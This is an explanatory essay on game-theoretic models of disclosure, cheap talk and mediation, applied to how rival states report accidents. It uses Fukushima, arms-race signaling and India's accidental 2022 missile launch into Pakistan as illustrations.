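Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura extended the result in 1990 to games in which several players hold private information and all of them act after the disclosures. This is closer to the position of two rivals that may both have had accidents. Roughly, all private information is revealed if each player can prove that it is no worse than it really is and always gains when the others think better of it. Under their conditions, as under Grossman's and Milgrom's, no player successfully hides anything in any equilibrium.

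Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014) asked the less demanding question of whether an equilibrium with full disclosure exists at all. Their answer uses a "worst-case type", an idea that Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, trace to them and to Seidmann and Winter (1997). Among all the states that could truthfully make a given vague statement, the worst-case type is one that none of the others would want B to mistake them for. If B assumes that it faces this type when it hears the statement, no state gains by being vague.

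In the example with s between 0 and 1, the worst-case type is always the state with the most severe accident. There may be no such type when B offers aid as well as imposing sanctions. Suppose a state with a mild accident wants B to think it was severe, to get more aid, while a state with a severe accident wants B to think it was mild, to avoid sanctions. If B takes silence to mean a mild accident, the state with the severe accident stays silent, and if B takes it to mean a severe accident, the state with the mild one does, so neither interpretation makes both states disclose.

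### How skeptical people are

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, turned the seller's problem into a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a receiver or showed nothing. The sender could not lie, and the receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. If the theory were right, receivers would treat silence as a 1, and senders would show every higher number.

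Senders showed favorable numbers but withheld unfavorable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence. Their guesses matched their stated beliefs, which suggests they misjudged what silence meant and were not just careless in choosing a number.

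A little credulity can hide a lot in the accident game. Say that there is a one-in-four chance that B treats silence as an average accident, 0.5, and that otherwise B works out correctly which states are silent. In equilibrium, every state with an accident worse than 0.8 keeps quiet. A careful B then reads silence as 0.9, the average of the hidden accidents, so the expected belief is

0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.8,

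and a state at exactly 0.8 is indifferent. More generally, if B is credulous with probability c, states hide everything above 1/(1 + c). At c = 0.5 that is the worst third of accidents, which are also the ones B most needs to hear about.

Governments employ intelligence analysts whose job is to be suspicious, so they may interpret silence better than the receivers in the experiment did. But a government that misreads a rival's silence may never learn what the rival was hiding. Governments also have to act on their suspicions, and an official who proposes treating a silent rival as if it had suffered the worst possible accident will have trouble persuading colleagues. The experiment is a decent reason to think that unraveling can stop short even when the evidence is perfect, but it is little help in estimating how far short it would stop between governments.

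### Full disclosure as one equilibrium among many

Even a perfectly skeptical B may not learn everything. Milgrom noticed that the salesman's game has an equilibrium in which the customer ignores every report, so the salesman says nothing useful. He dismissed it as "unnatural" because a customer who is shown precise and relevant facts has no reason to ignore them. The solution was to consider only equilibria in which the customer responds sensibly to any report, even an unexpected one.

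That requirement is not always enough. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang 2019) studies a fund manager who can cut off the early part of a trading record before showing it to investors. Investors do not know when the record began, so they can never be sure they have seen all of it. In one equilibrium the manager shows nothing, because investors would take any disclosed return as a sign that the manager had cut many earlier losses. A state could likewise stay silent if its rival treated each admitted accident as proof of many hidden ones. Jiang excludes such equilibria by assuming that investors take an unexpected disclosure at face value and that the manager tells the whole truth whenever nothing else would leave the manager better off.

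A more practical difficulty arises when B has only a few possible responses. Milgrom's customer can buy any quantity, so each small improvement in the customer's opinion benefits the salesman. But governments often choose only whether to impose sanctions. In *Withholding Verifiable Information*, Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) analyze this case using a buyer who can buy nothing, a product, or the product with an add-on.

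Their example applies to A and B if severity replaces poor quality. B does nothing if it expects a severity of up to 0.25, imposes limited sanctions between 0.25 and 0.5, and imposes full sanctions above 0.5. Assume first that limited sanctions hurt A as much as full ones. In one equilibrium, every state with an accident of 0.5 or less says only that its accident was "no worse than 0.5". B expects 0.25 on average, so it does nothing. A state at 0.1 could prove that its accident was milder, but it would gain nothing because it already faces no sanctions. A state at 0.4 benefits because the milder accidents lower the average B expects. With full disclosure, only states up to 0.25 would have escaped sanctions.

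If limited sanctions cost A half as much as full ones, the equilibrium that is best for A is odder.

| B's response | With full disclosure | In A's best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| None | s up to 0.25 | s up to 0.31, or from 0.69 to 0.75 |
| Limited sanctions | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.31 to 0.69 |
| Full sanctions | above 0.5 | above 0.75 |

Some fairly serious accidents now go unpunished because the states that had them make the same statement as states with minor ones. If A's loss from full sanctions is 1, its average loss falls from about 0.63 under full disclosure to 0.44. The shared statement covers severities below 0.31 and between 0.69 and 0.75. No foreign ministry would announce those ranges, but a broad label such as "technical fault" could have a similar effect if it covered both trivial failures and a few grave ones.

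Full disclosure is still an equilibrium in this game, and it is B's best one. Shishkin and colleagues show that the informed side can also get any average payoff between the full-disclosure level and its own best. The theory therefore does not predict which of these outcomes two governments would reach, even if A could prove every fact about the accident.

Unraveling can also fail because B can tailor its response too closely. Ali and colleagues study cases in which the informed side never gains from revealing everything, such as a negotiation over policy. The current policy is at 0, and a party with a veto would prefer 3. It will accept anything up to 6, which is as far from 3 as 0 is. A proposer who knows this and wants the highest number possible will propose 6, leaving the veto holder no better off than before.

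Ali and colleagues find that such games have equilibria ranging from no disclosure to full disclosure. The accident game could be such a game if B responded to an accident with a demand that A could refuse, such as a limit on A's weapons program. If A proved exactly how badly the accident had set the program back, B could demand the most that A would accept. A could then stay silent whether the program was lightly damaged or crippled, because it would gain nothing by proving the damage.

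## Warnings that cannot be proved (from 1982)

Unraveling requires evidence that B can check, and A may have none to offer in the first hours after an accident. A's engineers may not yet know what happened. The evidence may be secret, because a laboratory's logs show what it was building. Or B may be unable to tell whether a record is genuine. In each case, A can only make claims that B cannot verify, which game theorists call cheap talk.

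Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a receiver can learn from messages it cannot verify when it and the sender want partly different things. Their sender and receiver are abstract, so applying the result to rival states is an analogy.

### What A can credibly say

Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, set out the standard version of the model. A knows the severity, s, of a hazard that also threatens B. To B, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A sends a message, and B chooses a level of precaution, x. B wants x to equal s, while A wants it to equal s + b, where b is A's bias. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants:

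B's loss = (x − s)²

A's loss = (x − s − b)²

Suppose both sides know that b is 0.1. If B took A's numbers at face value, A would report a hazard of 0.5 as 0.6 and get the precaution it wanted. B would learn to subtract 0.1, A would add more, and soon B could no longer infer the hazard from A's numbers.

A can still be believed if it says something coarser. Let it say only whether s is below or above a cut, c. B answers "below" with the average of that range, c/2, and "above" with (1 + c)/2. Neither kind of state gains by lying if a state exactly at the cut is indifferent, which means that the precaution it wants lies midway between B's two answers:

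c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

c = ½ − 2b

At b = 0.1 the cut is 0.3, and B chooses a precaution of 0.15 or 0.65. When s = 0.2, A would like a precaution of 0.3. It tells the truth and gets 0.15, because the only lie available would get it 0.65, which is much further from 0.3. The cut reaches zero at b = 0.25, and at that value or above, A can say nothing credible.

With a smaller bias A can make finer distinctions. Each range is longer than the one below it by 4b.

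| Bias (b) | Most statements B can believe | Cuts | B's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | six, closest together near 0 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

The bias also hurts A. A's expected loss is B's plus b², or about 0.041 at b = 0.1. If A could commit to telling the exact truth, it would lose only 0.01. A record of honest warnings can partly replace such a commitment. As in Milgrom's game, there is also an equilibrium in which B ignores whatever A says, and here it exists at every level of bias. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, before A learns s, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most distinct statements.

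A state with a positive bias wants its rival to slow down. If A's reactor has failed and B is building a similar one, a frightening account of the failure may stop B's work for longer than the danger warrants. Warnings about AI from a competitor in the same race invite suspicion of this motive. A state with a negative bias plays the danger down to avoid sanctions. The arithmetic mirrors the positive case, so at b = −0.1 the cut is 0.7. A state can therefore be fairly precise when it speaks against its known bias, as when one known to exaggerate reassures or one known to play things down raises the alarm.

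In the basic accident game, A's loss depends only on how bad B thinks the accident was. Cheap talk then conveys nothing, because every state sends whichever message worries B least. A's word is informative only if A also suffers when B responds wrongly. Suppose A bears a share w of B's loss, and also loses k for each unit of B's response because precautions come with trade restrictions. A's loss is then

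w(x − s)² + kx,

and A behaves like a sender with a bias of −k/(2w). With w = 1 and k = 0.2 the bias is −0.1, and B can believe two different statements. If A bears only 0.4 of B's loss, the bias is −0.25 and B can believe nothing. By this reasoning, a pathogen that could return across the border makes A's warning more credible than a hazard that would stay in B.

### Why a government admits an accident but not its scale

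On March 11, 2011, a tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of them melted down. The government said at once that the accident was serious, but the public did not learn how serious for months. Officials avoided the word "meltdown" and replaced a spokesman who had acknowledged the possibility. The American military received data on the spread of radioactive material within days, but the Japanese public did not get it until March 23.

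A cheap-talk model of this accident explains why even a government that cares about the public might be vague about how bad things are. The situation can be normal, bad or the worst possible (severity 0, 1 or 2). Severity equals an outside shock, which is 1 or 2 with equal probability, minus the government's competence, which is 0 or 1. A serious accident is therefore evidence of incompetence. The government puts weight h on the public's welfare and weight k on the public's trust, which is the probability people assign to the government being competent.

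Suppose k is five times h. What the government reveals then depends on how much people trusted it beforehand.

| Trust beforehand | What the government reveals | What it blurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Whether there has been an accident | Whether the accident is bad or the worst |
| 0.2 | Whether the worst has happened | Whether the situation is normal or bad |

These are the only informative equilibria in which the government always sends the same message in the same situation. If k is twice h, there is an equilibrium with full honesty at either level of trust. If k is nine times h, the government's messages reveal nothing.

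Admitting the worst kind of accident always destroys trust, because only an incompetent government can have one. If trust starts at 0.8, admitting only that "there has been an accident" leaves it at 0.67, so a government facing the worst has good reason to stay vague. If trust starts at 0.2, hiding the worst among the milder cases leaves it at only 0.33, too small a gain to justify leaving people unprotected.

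The Japanese record roughly fits the model. Between 1978 and 2006, when trust in the government's handling of nuclear power was low, 20 lesser accidents stayed completely hidden, while the public learned immediately of eight that were more serious. Trust had risen by 2011, and at Fukushima the government was vague about the worst of the accident. But nobody measured k and h independently, and it is easy to choose values that fit afterwards.

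The model's audience is the public. The model would apply to a rival if A cared whether B thought it competent, for instance because a state that cannot control its weapons looks weak. Fukushima also suggests that a government that fears losing its own citizens' trust may tell foreign forces things it withholds at home.

### When both states are afraid

In the models so far, only B acts on what it hears. But after an accident, both states may fear each other and consider arming. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that cheap talk can make a large difference in this situation, provided that truly aggressive states are rare.

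In one game, two states decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each state has its own cost of building, c, which only it knows. A state that builds alone gains μ. A state that refrains while its rival builds loses d, which is more than c.

| A state's payoff | Rival builds | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| It builds | −c | μ − c |
| It refrains | −d | 0 |

States with c below μ build whatever the rival does. All the others would refrain if they were sure that the rival would too. Yet a tiny share of aggressive states can be enough to start a race. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with d = 1.25 and μ = 0.001, so that one state in a thousand always builds. States with slightly higher costs then build as a precaution, which gives the next group a reason to build, and after 25 rounds of this reasoning every state does. Write F(c) for the share of states whose cost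 is c or less. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a race is certain whenever

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible c.

The condition fails, and the spiral can stop, if states with low costs are sufficiently scarce.

Each state can now call itself a dove or a hawk before it decides whether to build. These messages can be informative even though every state wants its rival to refrain, and so seems to have a reason to say "dove". In one equilibrium, the states that say "hawk" are those with fairly low costs, which care most about matching what the rival does. Two hawks both refrain, because each can infer that the other is not the kind that always builds. If a hawk meets a dove, both build. The most aggressive states call themselves doves, as the peaceful ones do, and then build anyway.

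With the numbers above, about 93% of states are sincere doves, just under 6% are false doves and fewer than 2% are hawks. Neither state builds in 86% of pairings, one builds alone in 10%, and both build in 4%. Sincere doves accept the risk of being cheated because false doves are rare. Baliga and Sjöström's example of a false dove is Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 without intending to respect it.

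This game does not include an accident, but an accident that exposed a secret weapons program could set off the same spiral of precaution. If so, a conciliatory message might stop the spiral even though B could not verify the message.

### "It was an accident, not an attack"

Cheap talk is much weaker when B has already seen something that looks like an attack. Suppose B detects a missile launch or a disabled power grid, and one such event in ten is deliberate. B loses 100 if it waits during an attack and 10 if it strikes back after an accident. On average, it loses 10 by waiting and 9 by striking back, so it strikes back.

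A says it was an accident. If only half of all attackers said this, the claim would lower the chance of an attack to about 5%, and B would wait. But every attacker would then make the claim, since it would delay retaliation and do the attacker no harm. The chance would then return to 10%, and B would strike back. An innocent A still has to say it, because a state that said nothing would stand out.

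Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, models crises in which a threatened state can respond by arming, finding new allies or striking first. He finds that costless statements by an adversary can change beliefs about its intentions. Because a threat might provoke these responses, a state has a reason not to make one lightly. Claiming an accident, by contrast, does not provoke them. It may bring blame and demands for compensation, but an attacker would gladly accept those.

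Baliga and Sjöström make a similar distinction. Talk helps in their game because each state is unsure what the other wants. They say that talk cannot solve the problem of an imperfect warning system, and that their results do not apply to decisions about starting a war if striking first brings a large advantage. A hotline message that arrives after the alarm may therefore do little by itself. Earlier talk could do more, because if it had persuaded B that only one such event in twenty was deliberate, B would wait even if it did not believe the message.

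The event itself may also support the claim that it was an accident, because a state is unlikely to begin a war with a single unarmed missile like the one India misfired into Pakistan in 2022.

### Asking someone else to vouch for it

A could ask a third party to confirm its story, but the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that a neutral one is less credible than one biased toward the listener. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2002), a working paper published as a journal article in 2003, models a mediator who advises one state on whether its opponent would fight. A mediator who cares only about preventing war will always say that the opponent would fight, because this makes the listener lower its demands. The listener knows this and ignores the advice. It will believe a mediator who partly shares its interests, because that mediator would also have told it if the opponent were bluffing.

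Kydd compares warnings given in two wars. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, whose sympathies were with Britain, sent word to Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. They did not believe it. In 1999 Russia, which was closer to Serbia, warned the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and he accepted a deal. Two cases cannot establish that a warning is more likely to be believed when it comes from a sympathetic source, particularly as NATO had been bombing Serbia for weeks.

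By analogy, a neutral peacemaker would tell B that the launch was an accident whether or not it was. B would have more reason to believe its own ally, which would want B to know about a real attack. But the ally would need its own information, because A would lie to a mediator for the same reasons it would lie to B. Such mediators are hard to find because, as Kydd points out, those who know the other side well often come to sympathize with it.

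Neutral experts may do better on questions of fact that both sides are unsure about. States could believe a technical agency about which isotopes a reactor released and still doubt its judgment on whether the release was deliberate. Mediators can also have other reasons to be honest. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, argue that democratic mediators risk more by lying because their news media are more likely to expose it. In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, Kydd finds that a mediator's desire to keep a reputation for honesty can offset a limited amount of bias.

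A neutral mediator can also help by passing on less than it hears. Blume and colleagues recount Roger Myerson's example of an unreliable carrier pigeon that can convey information a reliable messenger could not. Unreliable delivery also helps in Crawford and Sobel's model. Take b = 0.25, where direct talk is useless, and suppose that one warning in five gets lost. In equilibrium, A sends a warning whenever s is above 0.21. B responds to a warning with a precaution of 0.61. If it hears nothing, it chooses 0.32, because a warning may have been lost. A state with a mild hazard that stays silent therefore gets more precaution than it would if every warning arrived, so it no longer needs to exaggerate. B's expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.064.

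Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, prove that the best mediator in this model must add this kind of randomness. The mediator outperforms direct conversation only when b is between 1/8 and 1/2. Below 1/8, two rounds of direct talk do equally well, and above 1/2 nothing helps. The scheme is hard to use in practice because A must not be able to learn that its warning was lost and resend it. Few governments would accept a crisis channel that deliberately dropped one warning in five.

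### Gestures and partial evidence

A costly signal, such as grounding a missile force after a malfunction, can succeed where talk fails. Slantchev (2004) points out that mobilizing an army uses up money whatever happens next and also improves the state's chances if war comes. A state that wants to prove an accident needs a signal that worsens its chances in a war. Suppose an attacker would gain 50 if B hesitated. Offering 10 in compensation wouldn't prove innocence, because an attacker would pay it too. Grounding the force might reduce an innocent state's payoff by 5 and an attacker's by 60, so only the innocent state would do it. But B has to be able to see that the force is grounded before it decides, and in a missile crisis it may have only minutes. Grounding the force also leaves A exposed if B turns out to be the aggressor.

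Some claims can be faked, but only with difficulty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this as a middle ground between verifiable disclosure and cheap talk. If A has to forge instrument readings to exaggerate a hazard, it may exaggerate less, and B can learn more from its reports. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) lets the sender use both cheap talk and messages that are hard to falsify. As falsifying gets easier, the outcome approaches that of pure cheap talk, so if A can easily forge its readings, B learns little more from them than from A's word.

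Partial evidence can still be more useful than talk. In the earlier example with b = 0.1, B's sensors might be able to confirm only whether s is above or below 0.5.

| What B has to go on | B's expected loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.083 |
| A's word alone | 0.031 |
| Sensors alone | 0.021 |
| Both | 0.015 |

A's statements add little once the sensors have narrowed the range. Within a range of width r, A can be credible only if its bias is less than r/4. When the sensors place s in the upper half, A can credibly tell B only whether s is above or below 0.55. If A's bias were 0.125 or more, it could add nothing to what the sensors show.

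## Why states can still stay silent (from 1983)

Governments also keep quiet about accidents they could prove. By Grossman's and Milgrom's reasoning they shouldn't, because B would treat silence as the worst possible news. In the 1980s, accounting researchers found two explanations for why companies don't publish everything they know. Disclosure may itself harm the company, and investors may not know whether it has anything to disclose. These models describe managers and investors, so the applications to states below are analogies.

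### When telling has a cost

Jovanovic in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983 added a fixed cost to disclosure, which could be the expense of producing and verifying the information or the proprietary cost of letting a competitor have it. Stanford accounting lecturer Smith shows in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that a firm facing this cost discloses only news above a cutoff.

To adapt this to accidents, return to the unraveling example, in which B knows that A has had an accident and severity is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Proving the severity now costs A an extra k, because the proof reveals how the failed system worked. If states with accidents worse than t stay silent, B reads silence as the average of those accidents, (1 + t)/2. A state exactly at the cutoff loses the same either way:

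t + k = (1 + t)/2

t = 1 − 2k

With k = 0.1, states disclose accidents with a severity of up to 0.8 and hide the worst fifth, so B takes silence to mean an average severity of 0.9. Unraveling stops at 0.8 because a state with an accident of 0.85 would lower B's estimate by only 0.05 if it disclosed, and would lose 0.1 by doing so. If k is 0.5 or more, no state discloses anything.

Smith mentions a common criticism of the model, that the cost should depend on the news. This dependence makes a large difference for accidents. Here are three costs that all average 0.1 over the whole range of severities.

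| Cost of disclosing | Why it might look like this | Accidents disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 × s | Explaining a grave failure gives away more of the design | 71% |
| 0.1 | Every report gives away the same secrets | 80% |
| 0.2 × (1 − s) | A reactor burning in full view has few secrets left | 100% |

Disclosure costs are a pure loss to A on average. A loses an average of 0.5 from B's beliefs whatever disclosure policy it chooses, and with a fixed disclosure cost k of 0.1, reporting 80% of accidents adds another 0.08. Smith points out that a firm in this position would prefer to commit never to disclose. A would too if it ignored everything B could do with a warning.

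The disclosure cost, k, can also fall with time. In the lecture slides *Verrecchia (1983)*, Zhu suggests that this may be one reason why companies publish some figures late. While a failed design is still secret, k might be 0.3 and the cutoff 0.4. A few years later, when the design is obsolete, k might be 0.1 and the cutoff 0.8. If each date is taken separately, a state with an accident of 0.6 would stay silent at first and publish the details once the design was obsolete.

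### When there may be nothing to tell

Managers also withhold information that no competitor could use. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains this without assuming a disclosure cost. Investors don't know whether a manager has any news, and a manager without news can't prove it, so investors can't tell a silent manager with bad news from one with no news. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) developed the model and also found that managers disclose some news and withhold the rest.

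In the accident game, the states with nothing to show are those that have had no accident. Suppose that an accident happens with probability q, that proof is free, and that B never finds out by itself. States with accidents worse than t stay silent, as do all the states without one. After silence, B expects a severity of

μ = q(1 − t²) / [2(1 − qt)].

The top of this fraction comes from the hidden accidents, and 1 − qt is the probability that A is silent. A state at the cutoff gains nothing by proving its severity, so t = μ. That gives qt² − 2t + q = 0, and

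t = (1 − √(1 − q²))/q.

This formula is an illustration built on the published models, and neither Dye nor Jung and Kwon wrote about accidents.

At q = 0.8, the cutoff is a severity of 0.5. Of 1,000 states, 800 have had an accident. The 400 with milder accidents prove they had one, while the 400 with worse accidents and the 200 with none stay silent. The hidden accidents have an average severity of 0.75, so B expects a silent state's severity to be (400 × 0.75)/600 = 0.5. A state whose accident has a severity of 0.5 is therefore indifferent between proving it and staying silent.

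The result is much worse when accidents are rare. The last column of the table shows results for the same range of severities under Dye's original assumption that a sender with no evidence has average news.

| Probability of an accident, or of having news (q) | Accidents disclosed | News disclosed in the company version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 69% |
| 0.95 | 72% | 82% |
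| 0.99 | 87% | 91% |

A firm whose manager has no information is worth the average, so investors think rather poorly of any silent firm, and every manager with better-than-average news discloses it. A state without an accident, by contrast, has the best possible news. When most silent states have had no accident, observers think well of any silent state, and even a state with a small accident prefers to stay silent. Applying the company result directly to accidents would therefore make governments seem far more open than the theory implies.

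Concealment harms the states that have had no accident. At q = 0.8, B treats each of them as if it had had an accident of 0.5. They would gain most from a way to prove that nothing happened, and giving them one would also lead more of the other states to disclose their accidents. Suppose that at q = 0.1, nine in ten accident-free states could show B continuous records from sealed instruments. Only 90 of the 900 accident-free states would still be silent for lack of proof. B would then suspect silent states much more, and the share of accidents disclosed would rise from 5% to 28%.

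Smith suggests that disclosure costs better explain a company's silence when its managers obviously have the information, as when they black out parts of a contract they must file. When results arrive at unknown times, as in drug trials, Smith suggests the better explanation is doubt about whether managers have the information. By analogy, the cost model suits an explosion that foreign seismometers have recorded, and the doubt model suits a failure inside a closed laboratory.

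### Adding detection and a penalty

Now let B discover a hidden accident with probability d, in which case A loses s + F. If B discovers nothing, A loses μ, the severity B expects after undetected silence. A discloses if

s ≤ d(s + F) + (1 − d)μ,

which rearranges to

s ≤ μ + dF/(1 − d).

When μ = 0, this becomes the simple reporting condition from the inspection games, so suspicion adds to the effect of detection and punishment. B is also less suspicious than before, because it has already caught some of the states that were hiding something.

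| | Disclosed, q = 0.8 | Disclosed or detected, q = 0.8 | Disclosed, q = 0.1 | Disclosed or detected, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detection | 50% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| d = 0.2, F = 0 | 46% | 57% | 4% | 23% |
| d = 0.2, F = 1 | 68% | 74% | 29% | 43% |

Detection without a penalty makes states slightly less willing to disclose, because B worries less about silence when it has looked and found nothing. B still learns of more accidents overall because it discovers some by itself. At q = 0.1, the penalty alone would produce a cutoff of 0.25, and suspicion adds only about 0.04.

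Suspicion doesn't reduce the penalty needed for complete disclosure either. If every state that had an accident reported it, silence would mean that nothing had happened, so μ would be zero and, at d = 0.2, F would still have to be 4.

Who gets paid the penalty also matters. In *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, Dye (2015) studies a seller who must compensate the buyer, in proportion to the overpayment, if an investigation later shows that the seller hid bad news. Over a wide range of cases, higher damages make the seller disclose less, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset the seller says nothing about, which makes silence more profitable.

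A treaty that made A compensate B for hidden accidents could have the same effect. Let q be 0.8, and suppose B responds to silence first and has an even chance of discovering the truth later. A must then pay B the full amount by which B underestimated the accident. If B softens its response to silence because it expects this money, the share of accidents disclosed falls from 50% to 38%. The fixed F in the table has no such effect because B doesn't receive it. (In the inspection games, a payment to B had the advantage of encouraging it to monitor. Here B's chance of discovering the truth is fixed.)

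### Who doubts what

In the model, B is unsure whether an accident has happened (q), which protects A if it conceals one. But A is also unsure whether B already knows or soon will (d), and this discourages A from concealing.

A's decision depends on what A believes about d, and A may be wrong. If B has a satellite that A doesn't know about, B will catch some concealments with it, but the satellite won't make A more willing to report. B could therefore gain by revealing what its sensors can do, though A might then learn how to evade them.

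If A is certain that B knows, the severity of the accident no longer affects the choice. A loses s + k by speaking and s + F by staying silent, so it speaks only if F, the penalty for silence, exceeds k, the added loss from speaking. A government may therefore stay silent about an event that everyone has seen because it would lose more by admitting it.

### Outside news and the timing of disclosure

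In the models so far, A decides only once whether to disclose. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) lets firms choose when to disclose. Investors don't know whether or when a firm has learned something, and news about the wider market may reach them at any time. Bad market news can make firms release their own information immediately, while good market news delays disclosure. Announcements of bad news therefore tend to cluster.

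Something similar happens in the accident game. Suppose B puts the probability of an accident at 0.1, so the cutoff is about 0.05, and A is hiding an accident of 0.3. A satellite then photographs smoke over one of A's laboratories, and B raises its estimate to 0.8. The cutoff rises to about 0.5, so A does better to prove at once that its accident was only 0.3.

In the model of Acharya and colleagues, bad news triggers disclosure only if firms could have disclosed before the news arrived. The satellite example doesn't need this condition because the photograph changes B's estimate of whether there was an accident, whereas market news changes only how much investors expect a firm to be worth.

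Firms have a reason to wait even when their news is good enough to publish. Acharya explains in a summary of the paper that disclosure is irreversible, so a firm that discloses early gives up the chance that outside news will raise its share price even more. Firms may disclose nothing at all before an expected public announcement.

Suppose state A has had an accident of size 0.04, and each week it loses an amount equal to the size B believes the accident to be. If A stays silent this week, B believes the size is 0.05. Next week, outside news is equally likely to change that belief to 0.01 or 0.09. If A discloses proof of the accident now, it loses 0.04 in each of the two weeks, for a total of 0.08. If it waits, it loses 0.05 this week. Next week it stays silent and loses 0.01 if B's belief falls, or discloses and loses 0.04 if B's belief rises. Waiting therefore leads to an average total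 loss of 0.075, so A waits.

A late disclosure can also reveal that A was hiding something. Jung and Kwon noticed that if investors learn bad news independently and the manager then shows that things are less bad than they feared, the manager probably had the information all along. If A responds to a satellite photograph with last week's instrument readings, the readings prove that the accident was mild, but also that A kept quiet for a week. Even the warning may therefore incur the penalty, F.

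### The missile that landed in Pakistan

A 2022 accident between two nuclear-armed rivals shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. It began on the evening of March 9, according to the Pakistani military briefing reported by Dawn (2022).

- March 9, 6:43 p.m.: Pakistan's air defense center picked up a fast object inside India. The object turned toward Pakistan.
- March 9, 6:50 p.m.: It came down near the city of Mian Channu. It had crossed 124 km of Pakistani territory in 3 minutes and 44 seconds, at a height that airliners were using, and it damaged property but killed nobody.
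- March 10: Pakistan's military spokesman described the flight in public, said the object was probably a missile and certainly unarmed, and said it was "for the Indians to explain".
- March 11: India's Defence Ministry said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had led to "the accidental firing of a missile."

Kimball (2022) reports in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* that India took about 48 hours to confirm the launch. Either country could just as easily have called the other about the missile, because their armies have a hotline between their directors of military operations. They had used it in October 2011, when an Indian army helicopter strayed across the border in bad weather. Sethi (2024) writes in *Resilient Nuclear Crisis Communications* that, as far as the public knows, neither side used a hotline this time.

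The accident version of Dye's model fits this case badly because Pakistan had no doubt that something had happened. It had tracked the missile from near Sirsa in northern India to the point of impact. India must have been nearly certain that Pakistan would notice a missile landing near one of its cities. With d close to 1, India should have stayed silent only if disclosure would have harmed it more than silence.

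India had reasons to stay silent. An admission would invite questions about safety and about how many missiles India keeps ready to launch, and India had a deal to sell the same type, the BrahMos, to the Philippines. But silence risked retaliation. A later article by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) mentions reports that Pakistan had prepared a strike and held back. Even a small chance of such a strike should have outweighed the embarrassment. India also admitted the accident two days later anyway, so the delay spared it little of the harm. The cost model is better at explaining why India's statement was so short than why it was late.

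The rival explanation is that India was still finding out what had happened. Ruhee Neog, an Indian security analyst, considers this possibility in APLN's *An Accidental Missile Launch and a Lesson for Indian Communications*. But Neog also quotes Kapil Kak, a retired Indian air vice marshal, who thought the head of the air force would have known of the mistake within five minutes. USIP says India may not have tracked the missile's path. DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022) quotes the Indian statement as saying "It is learnt that the missile landed in an area of Pakistan", which suggests that India got this information from someone else.

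These accounts are compatible. The air force could have known within minutes that a missile had launched, and needed much longer to learn where it fell and what caused the launch. This resembles Dye's original model, in which the audience can't tell whether the sender has the facts. Pakistan could not see whether India was investigating or stalling. Incomplete facts are a good reason for not publishing a cause, but a much weaker reason for not using the hotline. India could have called to say that a missile had launched by mistake and that no attack was under way without knowing the crash site or the cause.

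India's admission came the day after Pakistan's briefing. Acharya and colleagues would predict that order if outside news forced the admission, but an internal inquiry that happened to take two days would have produced it too. Public evidence can't show which explanation is right. Records of when the air force informed ministers would help, but India has not published them.

Pakistan considered the explanation incomplete. It summoned India's chargé d'affaires and said such a serious matter needed more than "simplistic explanations" (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile*, 2022). It also asked for a joint investigation (CISAC, *Not much happened after India’s accidental cruise missile launch into Pakistan*). India held its own inquiry and dismissed the officers involved. Its defense minister told parliament that the government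 would review operating and maintenance procedures (Eastern Mirror, 2022).

India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but the BrahMos is a cruise missile. Two years after the accident, they had still not extended the agreement to cruise missiles. According to the Stimson Center (2024), India had little interest in doing so because a new agreement would have looked like a concession to Pakistan's criticism and would have put cruise missiles, which India presents as non-nuclear, on a par with ballistic ones.

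### Cost and doubt as one model

Accounting researchers long treated cost and doubt as competing explanations for silence. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) show that both are special cases of one model, in which the receiver doesn't know the sender's cost of disclosing. The model becomes Verrecchia's if the cost is always the same, and Dye's if it is either zero or infinite. Dye's model fits because having no evidence is like facing an infinite cost of producing it. In the accident game, the states with an infinite cost are those with no accident to document.

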